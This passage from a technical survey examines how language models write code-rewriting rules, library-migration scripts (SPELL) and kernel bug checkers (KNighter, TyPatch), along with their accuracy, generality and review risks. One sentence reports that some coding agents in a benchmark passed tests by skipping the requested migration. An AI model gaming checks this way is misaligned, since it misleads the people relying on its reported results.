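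The AST match could be too strict, since a bug often has more than one good fix. Allain and colleagues therefore ran the projects' tests on non-matching outputs for the two large bug-fix datasets. The best result came from GPT-5.4's ast-grep rules on BugsInPy, where 38 of 212 non-matching outputs passed. Counting these 38 as correct raises the success rate from 44.7% to 51.5% of all 559 changes. In GPT-5.4's other settings, no more than 4.6% of the non-matching outputs passed. For bug fixes, relying on a single reference answer accounts for only a small part of the shortfall.

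Library migrations may allow more alternatives, and the study had no tests for those. Thillen and colleagues had a related problem when agents wrote patterns to check refactorings. Some patterns required the code to match arbitrary choices by the original developer, so they used a model to filter these out.

### Why larger changes go wrong

In a one-line edit, the model has to describe one piece of old code and its replacement. A larger change has several parts, and an AST match requires all of them to be right. A model that got each of five independent edits right 90% of the time would get all five right 59% of the time.

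Inferring a rule is also difficult when the change adds code, because a pattern can only match existing code. To insert a new statement, the model must choose a nearby line as an anchor and write it back along with the addition. The rule will insert the statement in many wrong places if the anchor is too common, and will match only in the original file if it is too rare.

Changes also don't always follow the boundaries of the syntax tree. A change to two separate statements may need two rules in ast-grep or GritQL. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a rule for only part of such a change. GPT-5.4 more often handled it by capturing the entire function body with a metavariable such as `$$$BODY`, which a rule can then rewrite or remove.

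Comby probably has extra trouble with multi-line Python changes, because indentation is part of Python's grammar and a multi-line template can put its second line at the wrong depth. This would be untidy in Java but can break a Python program. The similarity scores fit this explanation. With GPT-5.4, Comby and ast-grep scored almost the same on small Python corrections, but on library migrations Comby reached only about 70% and ast-grep 89%. On the large Java fixes, Comby was slightly ahead. To compensate for the indentation problem, GPT-oss-120B used holes named `:[indent]` to capture the leading spaces, which made its rules longer and less general.

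Many bug fixes are also poorly suited to codemods because they apply in only one place. GPT-5.4's Comby rules for BugsInPy, with retrieval, averaged 186 characters, and metavariables made up only 4% of their patterns. (The column headings in the paper's table of rule sizes are wrong, and the sizes appear under the heading for the number of rules.) A long rule with almost no metavariables is close to a direct edit in another notation, so the reviewer reads the same old and new code as in a diff and doesn't get a rule that works elsewhere. The low scores on bug fixes are therefore weak evidence against using codemods for repetitive changes. The library migrations are a more relevant test, and GPT-5.4 reproduced only 40.1% to 57.6% of those even when its rules ran.

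Retrieval, which was meant to show the model more relevant samples, had mixed results in Allain and colleagues' tables. It clearly hurt Llama, whose failures rose on all six datasets and whose applicability on BugsInPy fell from 76.0% to 23.3%. But GPT-oss-120B became more accurate on five of the six, and GPT-5.4 had fewer failures on five and was more accurate on three. Allain and colleagues nonetheless conclude that retrieval hurt performance, probably because the collection was biased towards Python.

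GPT-5.4's accuracy fell most on BugsInPy, from 28.9% to 11.8%. BugsInPy is a Python dataset, so a mismatch in the kind of change seems a better explanation than a mismatch in language. The rules that Ramos and colleagues extracted mostly replace a single library call or change its arguments, so eight of them are a poor guide to a bug fix that rewrites half a function.

### Anti-unification and the metavariable ratio

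A rule can be correct on its own example and still be too narrow or too broad. Allain and colleagues measure this partly by the metavariable token ratio, the share of a pattern's tokens that are metavariables, or holes, rather than fixed names and symbols. The Comby pattern for `scaled_x_test` has a ratio of 25%, because two of its eight tokens are metavariables if each bracket, dot and equals sign counts as one token. The ratio ranges from 0% for a pattern of only fixed code to 100% for a pattern of only holes.

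GPT-5.4 wrote long, specific rules, with average ratios between 3% and 22%. Its rules were longer than GPT-oss-120B's in all 24 combinations of dataset and setting, and had a lower ratio in 19 of them. The baseline algorithm had ratios of up to 62%.

That baseline uses anti-unification, the classical method of generalizing from examples. Cerna and Kutsia (2023), in *Anti-unification and Generalization*, trace it to work by Plotkin and Reynolds in 1970. The method compares two expressions, keeps the structure they share and puts variables where they differ. One of their examples uses these expressions:

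`f(a, g(a, b))` and `f(c, g(c, d))`

The result is `f(x, g(x, y))`. The variable `x` appears twice because `a` fills both positions in the first expression and `c` fills both in the second. The expressions `f(x, y)` and plain `x` also cover both examples, but they discard structure the examples share. Anti-unification picks the least general expression that covers both, and simple expressions like these always have exactly one, apart from the choice of variable names.

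So the method itself is cautious. It becomes reckless in this study because of what it compares. The baseline takes the old and new versions of one change, and turns the tokens that they share into metavariables. But the shared tokens are the code that the developer left alone, and they often identify where the change belongs. In the `fit_transform` example for ast-grep, the developer only added `.astype(np.float32)`, so every token of the old line is also in the new one. If the algorithm replaces each shared name with a hole, the pattern becomes:

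`:[a] = :[b].:[c](:[d])`

This matches an assignment from nearly any method call. The engine will run such a rule without error. The baseline's applicability was at least 93% in Comby and GritQL, but its AST match was at most 36.4% in every language and often below 5%.

The Comby rule for test data is harder to judge, because the name `scaled_x_test` makes it very narrow but also keeps it correct. Replacing the name with a hole would make the rule match more test data, but also training data, where `fit_transform` is the right method. Calling `transform` there would raise an error if the scaler hadn't been fitted yet. Only the variable's name shows that this line handles test data, and other programmers will have chosen other names. The rule needs a condition based on how the program uses the data, which a one-line pattern can't express with any choice of metavariables.

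### Reading a narrow rule and a broad one

One of the rules that Allain and colleagues mention for its very high number of matches adds a class name to assertions, the checks that tests use:

`assert(:[var])` becomes `Assert.assert(:[var])`

Its ratio is 25% (one metavariable among four tokens), the same as for the `scaled_x_test` rule, although one pattern fits every assertion of this form in a codebase and the other may fit only one line. A reviewer can't use the ratio to predict how much code a rule will match, because that depends on how common the remaining fixed words are.

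As printed, the assertion rule can't work in current Java or Python, where `assert` is a reserved word and `Assert.assert(x)` is a syntax error. It may be shorthand for rules about methods such as `assertEquals`. With that name, the rule over-matches, though it looks harmless and takes only seconds to read. Comby also finds `assertEquals(` in calls that already have the class name, and turns `Assert.assertEquals(a, b)` into `Assert.Assert.assertEquals(a, b)`. A second run would do this to every call the first run had corrected. If the test class defines its own `assertEquals`, the rule would also turn calls to it into calls to `Assert.assertEquals`.

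The equivalent ast-grep pattern, `assertEquals($$$ARGS)`, should skip calls that already have the class name, because the name is part of the call's syntax tree. It would still match a bare `assertEquals` call that refers to a different method. A reviewer who read enough of the dry-run output would see both kinds of mistake.

A narrow rule might match only `assertEquals(expected, user.getName())`. The reviewer can see the exact code it will change, so approving it carries little risk. But it leaves the other assertions unchanged, and only a separate search for `assertEquals` would find them. If the model then writes a narrow rule for each result, the reviewer will soon have as much to read as with a set of diffs.

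Allain and colleagues tried to measure how general the rules were by running those that produced correct changes on every example in the same dataset. In 13 of the 16 settings for library misuse and bug fixes, GPT-5.4's median rule matched only once. In library migrations, where projects make similar changes, the median was between 2 and 12 matches. Some rules matched much more often, including 64 of GPT-5.4's ast-grep rules for one-statement Java fixes, which each matched more than 20 times.

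These counts include wrong matches, so a high count can mean that a rule is too generic. Llama's Comby rules without retrieval had some of the highest counts, and manual inspection found that many of them were far too generic. On JMigBench, the median GritQL rule had 91 matches for each of the three models, which is hard to explain as useful reuse in a dataset of only 45 changes. Checking whether each additional match produced a correct change would give a better measure.

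Ramos and colleagues broadened rules inferred from single examples by putting one hole in place of the arguments that the change didn't affect. They kept the names of classes, methods and keyword arguments fixed. In a sample of 15 rules, this raised the number of matches from 162 to 1,469. One of these rules, for the `set_index` method in the data-analysis library pandas, originally required a particular combination of arguments and matched twice. After generalization it matched 370 times.

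Most rules were still correct when their arguments were generalized. Ramos and colleagues checked 41 such rules by hand and found 9 wrong. A wrong rule can look as convincing as a correct one. One of their faulty rules, from a separate set, replaces `read_table(:[args])` with `read_csv(:[args])`, following a pandas notice that recommended `read_csv`. By default, `read_table` splits each line at tabs and `read_csv` splits it at commas, so some calls need an extra argument. Without it, a program may load each line as a single column and report no error. A reviewer has to know both functions to see the problem, because neither the rule nor its diffs mention tabs.

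They also applied 15 rules to 60 projects and ran the tests. One pandas rule caused most of the new test failures, 81 across four projects, because it also changed calls unrelated to pandas. The same rule worked correctly in other projects. The engine had run it without type information, so it could not determine whether the object a method was called on came from pandas.

Ramos and colleagues extended Comby with conditions such as `:[df].type == DataFrame` to supply that information. If the engine can't determine the type, it leaves the code unchanged, so the rule may miss code it should change. For most migrations, this is better than changing the wrong code, because a missed call to a removed function often causes an error that names the function, while a wrong replacement may go unnoticed.

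To make it clearer how broadly a rule should apply, Allain and colleagues suggest that users state their intent in words and that models split complex changes into smaller rules that a person can read separately. More examples also help. SPELL, a later system covered in the next section, builds its scripts from many examples and checks them with tests.

A reviewer could also ask for several rules from the same diff, perhaps from different models, and compare their dry runs. GPT-oss-120B produced 81 correct rules for which neither other model had an equivalent, so a weaker model can still add useful rules. The reviewer should first read the places that only some of the rules match, because the diff doesn't show whether the change was meant to apply there, while the places that every rule matches are probably the obvious cases.

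## SPELL's scripts for replacing one Python library with another

The models in the previous section wrote rules from a change that a developer had already made. A team that wants to replace one library with another often has no such change to learn from, because few public projects have made the same switch. *SPELL* (Ramos, Gamboa and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to invent the examples, then tries to turn each one into a script of linked rules. It succeeded for 61.6% of the examples, averaged over nine pairs of libraries. In tests on 18 real projects, 10 kept all their passing tests and two lost all of them.

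### Invented programs as examples

SPELL builds on MELT, a tool that Ramos and colleagues used to extract Comby rules from pull requests. MELT searched 1,179 pull requests to four data-science libraries and kept 683 rules, of which 461 were correct on manual inspection. But only about 12% of the pull requests yielded a correct rule, partly because many contained no usable example. MELT therefore also used GPT-4 to write short before-and-after examples for 200 of the pull requests, along with tests to compare the two versions. This produced 96 correct rules that could not have been extracted from the pull requests' own code.

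SPELL applies the same idea to replacing one library with another, without starting from a pull request. The model proposes 100 small programs that somebody could write with either library, such as a tool for encrypting files. For each program, it writes five implementations with the old library. For each implementation, it then writes five sets of tests and five versions that use the new library. SPELL prompts the model to keep the program's structure and function names and change only the library calls, so that the same tests can run on both versions.

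SPELL keeps an example only if a set of tests passes on both versions and executes at least 60% of the lines in each. If several combinations meet these conditions for one implementation, it keeps the one whose tests cover the most code. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote all the programs and tests, and 870 examples remained after filtering.

None of the 870 came from the tenth library pair, the data-analysis libraries pandas and polars. The model wrote working pandas programs for 58 use cases, but only two had a polars version that passed the tests, and neither met the coverage threshold. The tests relied on pandas objects such as its DataFrame tables, which polars programs can't use. Shared tests work best when a program takes and returns ordinary values such as text and numbers.

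### A rule graph for an encryption program

SPELL generates many examples but builds each script from one. It applies anti-unification, the generalization method described in the previous section, to each block of changed lines. This produces separate match-and-replace rules, although the algorithm can't infer a rule from a block that only adds lines. An agent running on GPT-4.1 then corrects the rules and joins them into a PolyglotPiranha graph.

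Ramos and colleagues illustrate this with a program that encrypts a document. The old version uses Fernet, a ready-made encryption scheme in Python's cryptography library. The new version uses the AES cipher from another library, PyCryptodome. Three rules make the main changes:

| Rule | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Import | `from cryptography.fernet import Fernet` | `from Crypto.Cipher import AES` |
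| Declaration | `cipher = Fernet(key)` | `cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_CBC)` |
| Encryption | `cipher.encrypt(document.encode())` | `iv + cipher.encrypt(padded_data)` |

In the actual script, metavariables such as `:[var]` and `:[data]` replace some of these names. (The new code also pads the document to a multiple of the cipher's block size. As printed, it never defines `iv`, the random starting value that PyCryptodome stores as `cipher.iv`.)

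The script starts with the import rule. After it matches, an edge leads to the declaration rule, which searches only the same file. The encryption rule then updates the encryption call. This order prevents over-matching. Many kinds of object have an `encrypt` method, and a stand-alone rule for `:[var].encrypt(:[data])` would rewrite calls on all of them. In a graph, the rule can run only where the script has already found a Fernet object.

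Each edge still needs a choice of scope. If a program creates `cipher` in one function and uses it in another, the encryption rule misses the call with a Function scope. A File scope would include it, but might also include an unrelated variable called `cipher`.

The agent receives the example, its tests, the inferred rules and a long introduction to PolyglotPiranha. In each iteration it can try a single rule, add rules to the graph, revise the graph or run the tests. If a script fails or changes nothing, SPELL returns the error or some likely causes. The agent stops when the tests pass or after 10 iterations. A script counts as a success if it removes every call to the old library and the resulting program passes the tests, even if the code differs from the model's own migrated version.

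### Results on generated programs

The "siblings" in this table are other programs the model wrote for the same use cases. A sibling counts as migrated if at least one script worked on it.

| Libraries | Examples | SPELL success | MELT success | Siblings migrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| json → orjson | 269 | 96.7% | 57.6% | 258 of 291 |
| logging → loguru | 114 | 85.1% | 72.8% | 64 of 93 |
| time → pendulum | 60 | 78.3% | 11.7% | 35 of 73 |
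| requests → httpx | 65 | 76.9% | 12.3% | 39 of 63 |
| lxml → BeautifulSoup | 32 | 59.4% | 0% | 0 of 21 |
| pathlib → pyfilesystem2 | 21 | 52.4% | 28.6% | 1 of 15 |
| cryptography → pycryptodome | 79 | 48.1% | 6.3% | 3 of 46 |
| argparse → click | 215 | 44.2% | 17.2% | 91 of 170 |
| jinja2 → mako | 15 | 13.3% | 0% | 0 of 3 |

SPELL did best on the pair json and orjson, which both read and write the JSON data format and have similar functions. It did worst on the pair jinja2 and mako, which fill in templates for web pages. Much of the code to change for that pair is inside strings, which PolyglotPiranha can't rewrite.

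The siblings are a better test of whether a script is reusable. The paper reports that the scripts migrated 491 of 774 siblings (63%), although the column adds up to 775. Excluding json, the rate falls to 48%. Real projects probably vary more than these siblings, because one model wrote all the siblings from the same descriptions.

The problem is clearest in the cryptography scripts. Nearly half of the examples produced a working script, but the scripts migrated only 3 of 46 siblings. The example programs used 59 different functions and methods from the cryptography library, compared with 4 from json, so a script made from one program often lacked rules that another program needed. Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that a script can't handle a usage that its example doesn't contain.

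They suggest combining SPELL with PyCraft, which Dilhara, Bellur and colleagues (2024) built to handle such variation and describe in *Unprecedented Code Change Automation*. PyCraft starts from a repeated change, such as replacing a loop that adds up a list with NumPy's `sum` function, and prompts a model for other ways to write the old code. It discards variants that fail tests or that programmers would be unlikely to write, then infers rules from the rest. An average of 58 variants per change passed these checks. Using these variants, PyCraft found 14 times as many places to change as an earlier tool, and maintainers accepted 72 of the 86 changes the researchers submitted to open-source projects.

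These extra rules reduce under-matching, but somebody has to read them. One of the paper's rules is for a loop that adds up `losses[i]` for each position `i`. The replacement has this form:

`:[[v0]] = numpy.sum(:[[v2]][:[v1]])`

When filled in, this becomes `loss = numpy.sum(losses[i])`, which sums one element instead of the whole list and uses an `i` that the loop no longer sets. The error may only be a misprint. It is visible in one line of the rule, but a reviewer would have to read the rules for unusual variants as carefully as the main one to catch it.

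SPELL also did much better than MELT, which succeeded on 22.9% of the same examples on average. MELT produces separate rules that apply anywhere in a codebase, while SPELL can limit where each rule runs. But as in Meta's experiment, only one side got feedback. The SPELL agent could run its rules and tests for up to 10 iterations, while MELT inferred its rules in a single pass. Ramos and colleagues did not test SPELL without the graph or without the feedback, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

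### Eighteen real projects

Ramos and colleagues then tried the scripts on three open-source projects for each of six library pairs. This table shows how many tests passed before and after each script ran:

| Libraries | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| json → orjson | 233 → 233 | 173 → 149 | 45 → 43 |
| logging → loguru | 411 → 411 | 2 → 2 | 2,499 → 0 |
| lxml → BeautifulSoup | 2,547 → 2,547 | 433 → 433 | 62 → 62 |
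| cryptography → pycryptodome | 139 → 127 | 13 → 11 | 8 → 0 |
| requests → httpx | 157 → 157 | 128 → 128 | 1 → 1 |
| time → pendulum | 308 → 308 | 6 → 5 | 1,585 → 147 |

The two largest losses were in pywbem, where none of 2,499 tests passed after 16 rewrites, and qutip, where 147 of 1,585 passed after 29. So few edits probably stopped so many tests because part of the program no longer loaded. Ramos and colleagues found that failures usually came from incomplete migrations, in which the script changed some code but not the other code that had to change with it. Such failures are easy to notice, and a developer can undo the edits, correct the script and run it again.

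Even with the simplest library pair, json and orjson, fewer tests passed after the migration in two of the three projects. One difference is that `dumps` returns text in json and bytes in orjson, so a rule that only renames the call will break any code that needs text.

The 10 successes are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers looked for projects whose library calls appeared in the scripts, then read each project and picked the best-matching script by hand. A team using SPELL would also have to pick a script, possibly from dozens for one library pair. Two of the successful projects also had only one or two passing tests.

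The old library also stayed installed, because the scripts don't usually cover every use of it. Any call that a script missed kept working, and the tests could still pass. Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Refactor Bench*, call this weakness of test-based scoring "Blindness", because an unmigrated project passes all its old tests. In their experiment, 30 of 520 runs by coding agents preserved the program's behaviour by skipping the migration, so they check separately that the old technology is gone. Each SPELL script changed between 1 and 317 places, but the SPELL paper doesn't report how many old calls remained.

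The SPELL paper doesn't report whether the tests executed the changed lines. For lxml and BeautifulSoup, which read web pages and similar files, the scripts failed on all 21 siblings, yet every test that had passed before still passed in all three real projects. In the largest of these, w3af, the script made only 10 edits in about 200,000 lines of code.

### Fernet and plain AES-CBC

The encryption example has a less obvious fault. According to the cryptography library's page *Fernet (symmetric encryption)*, nobody can read or manipulate a Fernet message without the key. Under the Fernet specification, this protection comes from encrypting the message with AES in CBC mode and adding an HMAC, a code computed with a secret key that reveals any later alteration. The new version keeps AES-CBC but drops the HMAC. PyCryptodome's *Classic modes of operation for symmetric block ciphers* warns that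 CBC and similar modes keep data confidential but don't protect its integrity.

Suppose an encrypted document begins with "pay 100". The new program uses CBC, so it recovers the first 16 bytes by combining the first decrypted block with `iv`, which is stored at the front of the encrypted output. Flipping a bit in `iv` therefore flips the same bit in the text. The characters 1 and 9 differ by one bit, so an attacker who can change the file and guess how it begins can turn "pay 100" into "pay 900" without the key. The new program would decrypt the altered file without an error, while Fernet would reject it.

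SPELL's tests are likely to miss this difference. Ramos and colleagues use file encryption to illustrate a good test, and recommend checking that decryption restores the original content instead of inspecting the encrypted output. That is sensible, because two correct programs will produce different encrypted bytes. But plain CBC and Fernet both pass this round-trip test. To catch the difference, a test would have to alter the encrypted data and check that decryption fails. The Fernet version would pass and the CBC version would not, so SPELL would discard the example before building a script from it.

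A round-trip test can also miss problems with existing data. A Fernet key is 32 bytes written as 44 characters of text, but `AES.new` expects the raw bytes and rejects a 44-byte key. Decoding the text removes the error, but half of those 32 bytes are Fernet's signing key, so using all 32 for encryption gives a different AES key from Fernet's. The new program also formats its output differently. A test that creates a new key and a new document will pass, but the new program won't be able to read the company's old documents.

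This example supports part of the case for reviewing rules, because the unsafe choice, `AES.MODE_CBC`, appears once in the script, however many files the script changes. A reviewer who knows that Fernet authenticates messages can spot it there and have the template changed to an authenticated mode, or to CBC with a separate HMAC. PyCryptodome's *Modern modes of operation for symmetric block ciphers* describes both options and notes that the HMAC combination is harder to get right.

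But a reviewer who doesn't know this about Fernet will probably approve the rule, and one approval removes the protection from every file that matches. Showing the reviewer 200 diffs instead probably wouldn't help, because each would contain the same plausible line. Running an automatic check on the script's output might help. For example, Semgrep publishes a rule that flags PyCryptodome ciphers in unauthenticated modes when no HMAC follows.

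If a model edited the files directly, it might choose CBC in some and an authenticated mode in others. Fewer files would be unsafe, but parts of the program might no longer be able to read one another's data. A reviewer who looked at several files might notice the inconsistency, but a reviewer who looked at only one might see a safe choice and assume the rest were the same.

### Direct edits between Python libraries

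Several studies have had models make library migrations directly, but none has compared direct edits with SPELL's scripts on the same projects. In *Using LLMs for Library Migration*, Islam, Jha and colleagues (2025) gave three models the files that developers had changed in 314 real migrations from PyMigBench, the source of the library migrations in the previous section. The best model, GPT-4o, got 57% of the migrations completely right. In another 18%, it made every required change but also others that could affect the program's behaviour. A reviewer of direct edits has to check every file for these additional changes.

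GPT-4o also got 94% of the individual changes right, but this figure leaves out 914 of the 2,910 changes because the model's answer was missing or contained a syntax error. If these count as failures, the share falls to 64%.

The model had an easier task here than in real use, because the researchers told it which files to change. In *MIGRATELIB*, Islam, Jha and colleagues (2025) later built a tool that finds the files itself, sends each to GPT-4o and runs the project's tests. They tried it on 717 migrations in 175 projects whose tests covered at least 80% of the code. In 27% of the migrations, all the tests that had passed before still passed with the model's edits alone.

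Two automatic repairs raised this to 32%. One restores code that the model left out, often at the end of long files. The other handles functions that have become asynchronous, whose callers now have to wait for a result. It finds those callers and uses LibCST to add the necessary keywords, so this part of the "direct" method is a handwritten codemod.

Some of the remaining errors came from editing one file at a time. In one project, the model renamed the class `EncryptedAlchemyBinaryField` to match the new library, despite an instruction in the prompt not to rename classes. This broke references to the class in other files. A script of reviewed rules would rename a class only if it included a rule for that.

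*Pig* (Kang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reduces such mistakes by giving the model less code. The tool shows the model one library call at a time with only the lines related to it, then copies the changed statement back into the original file and ignores most of the model's other edits. Across seven open models, this raised the average number of correctly migrated calls from 132.7 to 203.7 out of 364. The strongest model improved only from 221 to 243, so the method may add little to current models.

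These results measure different things:

| Method | What counts as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SPELL, generated examples | No old calls remain and the model's tests pass | 61.6% |
| SPELL, real projects | All previously passing tests still pass | 10 of 18 |
| GPT-4o, known files | Every recorded change is correct, with no risky extras | 57% of 314 |
| MigrateLib with GPT-4o | All previously passing tests still pass | 32% of 717 |
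| Pig with gpt-oss 20B | A library call is correct on manual inspection | 67% of 364 |

SPELL's results on real projects are most comparable to MigrateLib's, since both rely on the projects' existing tests. SPELL's rate is higher, at 10 of 18, but its researchers chose projects and scripts that suited each other, and they didn't require high test coverage. MigrateLib was run without human help on every suitable project its researchers found.

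SPELL and the PyMigBench study both cover migration between argparse and click, two libraries that read the options a user types after a command. In argparse, a program adds each option with a function call, while in click the options are labels above the function that uses them. A migration must therefore move code from one function to another, which is hard to express as a set of local patterns. SPELL produced a working script for 44.2% of these examples. In the PyMigBench study, models made 94% of the individual changes correctly. The gap between these figures is smaller than it appears, because a whole program is correct only if every change in it is correct.

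Scripts are cheaper only when many projects need the same migration. All the SPELL experiments cost under $100, or at most about $10 per library pair. At June 2026 prices, MigrateLib's 717 migrations would cost about $35, or 5 cents each, so $10 would pay for about 200. SPELL could be cheaper in practice, since a team wouldn't need a script from every example. Either way, the model costs less than an hour of a developer's time, so the time spent choosing, reviewing and repairing the changes matters more than the model's price.

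Newer agents can attempt much larger migrations by editing code directly, but they don't yet complete them reliably. *T2J-BENCH* (2026) had agents move 63 whole projects from PyTorch to JAX, both machine learning libraries. The best standard agent scored 0.676, while the benchmark's reference solution scored 0.980. Hong and colleagues set 20 harder tasks, such as replacing a project's programming language or web framework. Only 88 of 520 runs completed the migration and passed every fixed test. Other agents then spent an hour each looking for remaining differences from the original program, and found at least one in 60 of those 88 runs. Direct edits can therefore hide the same kind of fault as the Fernet rule, and a team that migrates 50 projects this way may have to check each one for it.

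## Semgrep-style rules and kernel checkers written by models

SPELL's encryption rules found the right code and replaced it with something weaker. A rule that only matches code can't do this damage, because it lists places for someone to review without changing the code. Static analysis tools, which examine programs without running them, have worked this way for decades, and models now write rules for them.

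### A Semgrep rule with and without a fix

Semgrep's *Rule-defined fix* gives a small example. Python provides the function `exit` for interactive sessions, and some Python installations lack it, so programs should call `sys.exit` instead. Slightly shortened, the matching half of the rule is:

```yaml
rules:
  - id: use-sys-exit
    languages: [python]
    severity: MEDIUM
    message: Use sys.exit instead of exit
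    pattern: exit($X)
```

Semgrep reports every call that fits the pattern. One more line turns the detector into a transformation rule:

`fix: sys.exit($X)`

Semgrep then shows the replacement as a suggestion, and writes it into the file only if the user adds the option `--autofix`.

The new call works only if the file has imported `sys`, and the rule neither checks for the import nor adds it. In a file without the import, the report is correct but the fix causes an error. The same page has a rule for web requests without a time limit, and its fix inserts a comma and `timeout=30` before the closing bracket. If the call already ends in a comma, as long Python calls often do, the match is still correct, but the fix leaves two commas in a row and Python can't parse the file.

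Teams have good reason to trust a rule's matches before they trust its rewrites, because a useful match only has to point to code worth reviewing, while an automatic rewrite also has to be correct everywhere it is applied. The *Autofix safety decision tree*, a guide for people who write rules for a linter plugin, separates the decision to report code from the decision to rewrite it. A report can include an automatic fix, a suggestion or no rewrite, and rule authors should choose a suggestion whenever the code's intended behaviour is uncertain.

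The security company Trail of Bits publishes *Semgrep Rule Creator*, a set of instructions that coding agents use to write and test Semgrep rules. Security Boulevard's *Autogrep* (2025) describes a system that turns security patches into Semgrep rules and filters out rules that are ineffective, too specific or redundant. In *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (2025), model-written rules for Semgrep and a similar tool had a precision of 85.2% and a recall of 91.8%.

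### KNighter's checkers for the Linux kernel

Some bugs are hard to describe with a pattern because they depend on what happened earlier in the program. In the Linux kernel, for example, drivers reserve memory by calling `devm_kzalloc`, which returns a null pointer if no memory is available. A driver that uses the pointer without checking it can crash the system. Developers have fixed this mistake at least six times since 2017, but the kernel has over 7,000 calls to the function.

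*KNighter* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to turn such patches into detectors. The model first reads the patch, its description and the whole function, then states the bug pattern narrowly, for example as unchecked results of `devm_kzalloc` rather than of every function that might return null. Next it plans a checker that marks the pointer as unchecked after the call, marks it as checked when the code tests it, and warns if the code uses it while it is still unchecked. Finally, it writes the checker in C++ for the Clang Static Analyzer, which follows the possible paths through a program.

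The system then runs the checker on the changed files as they were before and after the patch. The checker is "valid" if it gives fewer warnings on the patched files than on the originals, and fewer than 50 on the patched files. A checker that flagged every call to `devm_kzalloc` would fail, because the patch leaves the call in place. The same test could apply to rewriting rules. It would have exposed the rule that produced `Assert.Assert.assertEquals`, because that rule still matches code after the correction. But the test is lenient, since a checker can pass with 49 warnings on the patched files, or by recognising only the one function in the patch.

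With o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, the system produced valid checkers for 39 of 61 patches. Of the 22 failures, Yang and colleagues attribute 13 to the checker's code, seven to the plan and only two to misunderstanding the bug pattern. Most failed attempts produced checkers that compiled and ran but could not distinguish the buggy code from the patched code, usually because they found no bug in either.

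Each valid checker then ran on the whole kernel, and a model classified a sample of five warnings as true or false. If a checker gave at least 20 warnings and more than one in the sample was false, the model revised it, up to three times. One early checker warned about a pointer that the driver had tested with `if (unlikely(!pmx))`. The checker didn't recognise the test because of the word `unlikely`, which only tells the compiler which branch is rare. A revised checker had to drop the false alarms and still pass the before-and-after test. 37 checkers met the standard, 11 of them after revision.

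Sixteen of the 37 checkers found nothing, which the standard allows. The others produced 90 reports that the model considered real bugs. People confirmed 61, so 32.2% were false alarms. In most of the false alarms, the checker looked for the right pattern but did not account for a condition, such as an earlier check of the pointer. A separate sample of 79 unfiltered reports contained seven real bugs. When the model filtered them, it kept all seven and discarded 50 of the 72 false alarms, though seven real bugs are too few to show that it rarely discards one.

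The project found 92 new bugs in total, counting those found by checkers from another 100 patches. Kernel developers confirmed 77 and fixed 57, and 16 received CVE numbers, which identify publicly known vulnerabilities. The conference version of *KNighter* (2025) raises the number of CVEs to 30. The bugs had been in the kernel for 4.3 years on average. Smatch, a kernel analyzer with rules written by experts, found none of the bugs that Yang and colleagues used for comparison.

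Yang and colleagues also describe the checkers as transparent and readable, but they did not test this with reviewers. The checkers average 125.7 lines, nearly four times the length of Meta's transforms, and a reader has to know how the Clang Static Analyzer represents memory to understand them.

### TyPatch's restricted rules

In *TyPatch*, Wang, Li and Li (2026) argue that the model should not have to write most of that code. They examined 20 attempts by KNighter's workflow, with newer models, to build a checker from a patch for one missing null check. All 20 plans were right and all 20 checkers compiled, but only two could distinguish the unpatched code from the patched code. One checker stored its note about the pointer under one key and looked it up under another, so it never gave a warning.

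In TyPatch, the model describes only the states an object can be in and the events that move it from one to another. For the same patch, the rule amounts to this:

| State of the pointer | Event | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Untracked | `devm_kzalloc` returns it | Possibly null |
| Possibly null | The program takes the "not null" branch of a test | Not null |
| Possibly null | The program uses it | Bug |
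| Not null | `devm_kzalloc` returns a new result | Possibly null |

Shared analysis code handles the rest, following the pointer when the program copies it to another variable and analyzing each branch of a conditional separately. The model doesn't write this code, so it can't introduce mistakes there.

A fixed format also makes automatic checks easier. TyPatch checks that every function named in a rule's calls appears in the patch or the source code around it, and that the listed events lead to the bug state. The model gets two chances to correct a rule. Models with more freedom often invent names or break the syntax. *DNA* (2026), which describes a system that turns patches into queries for the analyzer CodeQL, treats invented names as a key failure. In *QLPro* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the best single model wrote CodeQL queries that compiled 70% of the time, rising to 90.9% when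 a second copy of the model helped with repairs.

Wang and colleagues ran both systems on the same 38 patches:

| Model | System | Patches with an accepted rule or checker | Tokens used | Reports | Real | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | TyPatch | 31 | 0.85 million | 4,584 | 214 | 4.67% |
| GPT-5.5 | KNighter | 27 | 7.28 million | 4,804 | 15 | 0.31% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | TyPatch | 25 | 0.98 million | 1,735 | 158 | 9.11% |
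| DeepSeek-v4-pro | KNighter | 23 | 9.88 million | 2,178 | 58 | 2.66% |

Unlike KNighter, TyPatch doesn't check a rule by running it on the code before and after the patch. The report counts were also taken before the filtering that gave KNighter its much better published rate. Even so, with both models, TyPatch found more real bugs than KNighter and used about a tenth of the tokens.

The restricted format also leaves less to review. A reviewer checks whether the rule tracks the right object and names the right functions and the right branch. These checks concern the bug, so a kernel developer can do them without knowing how the analysis code works. In a larger run with 100 patches and three models, Wang and colleagues compared all 249 rules with their patches and found that 236 preserved the essential relation.

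A rule can be faithful to its patch and still produce mostly false alarms. The three sets of rules gave 14,159 reports, of which 1,132 (8%) were real. These came to 559 distinct bugs, and developers have confirmed 121 of them. The 13 unfaithful rules produced 340 of the reports, so rejecting all 13 would have removed less than 3% of the false alarms. The other false alarms came from rules that looked right. One likely reason is that the shared code keeps a report unless it can prove that the path is impossible. A restricted rule is easier to review, but somebody still has to examine the shared code once and the matches of each rule. In the comparison of 38 patches, three overly broad rules produced 2,729 of the 4,584 reports under GPT-5.5. Counting the matches per rule would reveal such rules.

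The format also excludes some bugs. From one patch, KNighter generated a checker for drivers that copy text into a buffer without leaving a byte for the zero that marks its end. The checker found the same mistake elsewhere in the kernel, now recorded as CVE-2024-50259. TyPatch can't express such limits, so it should return no rule for the patch.

### SESAA's queries and the second model

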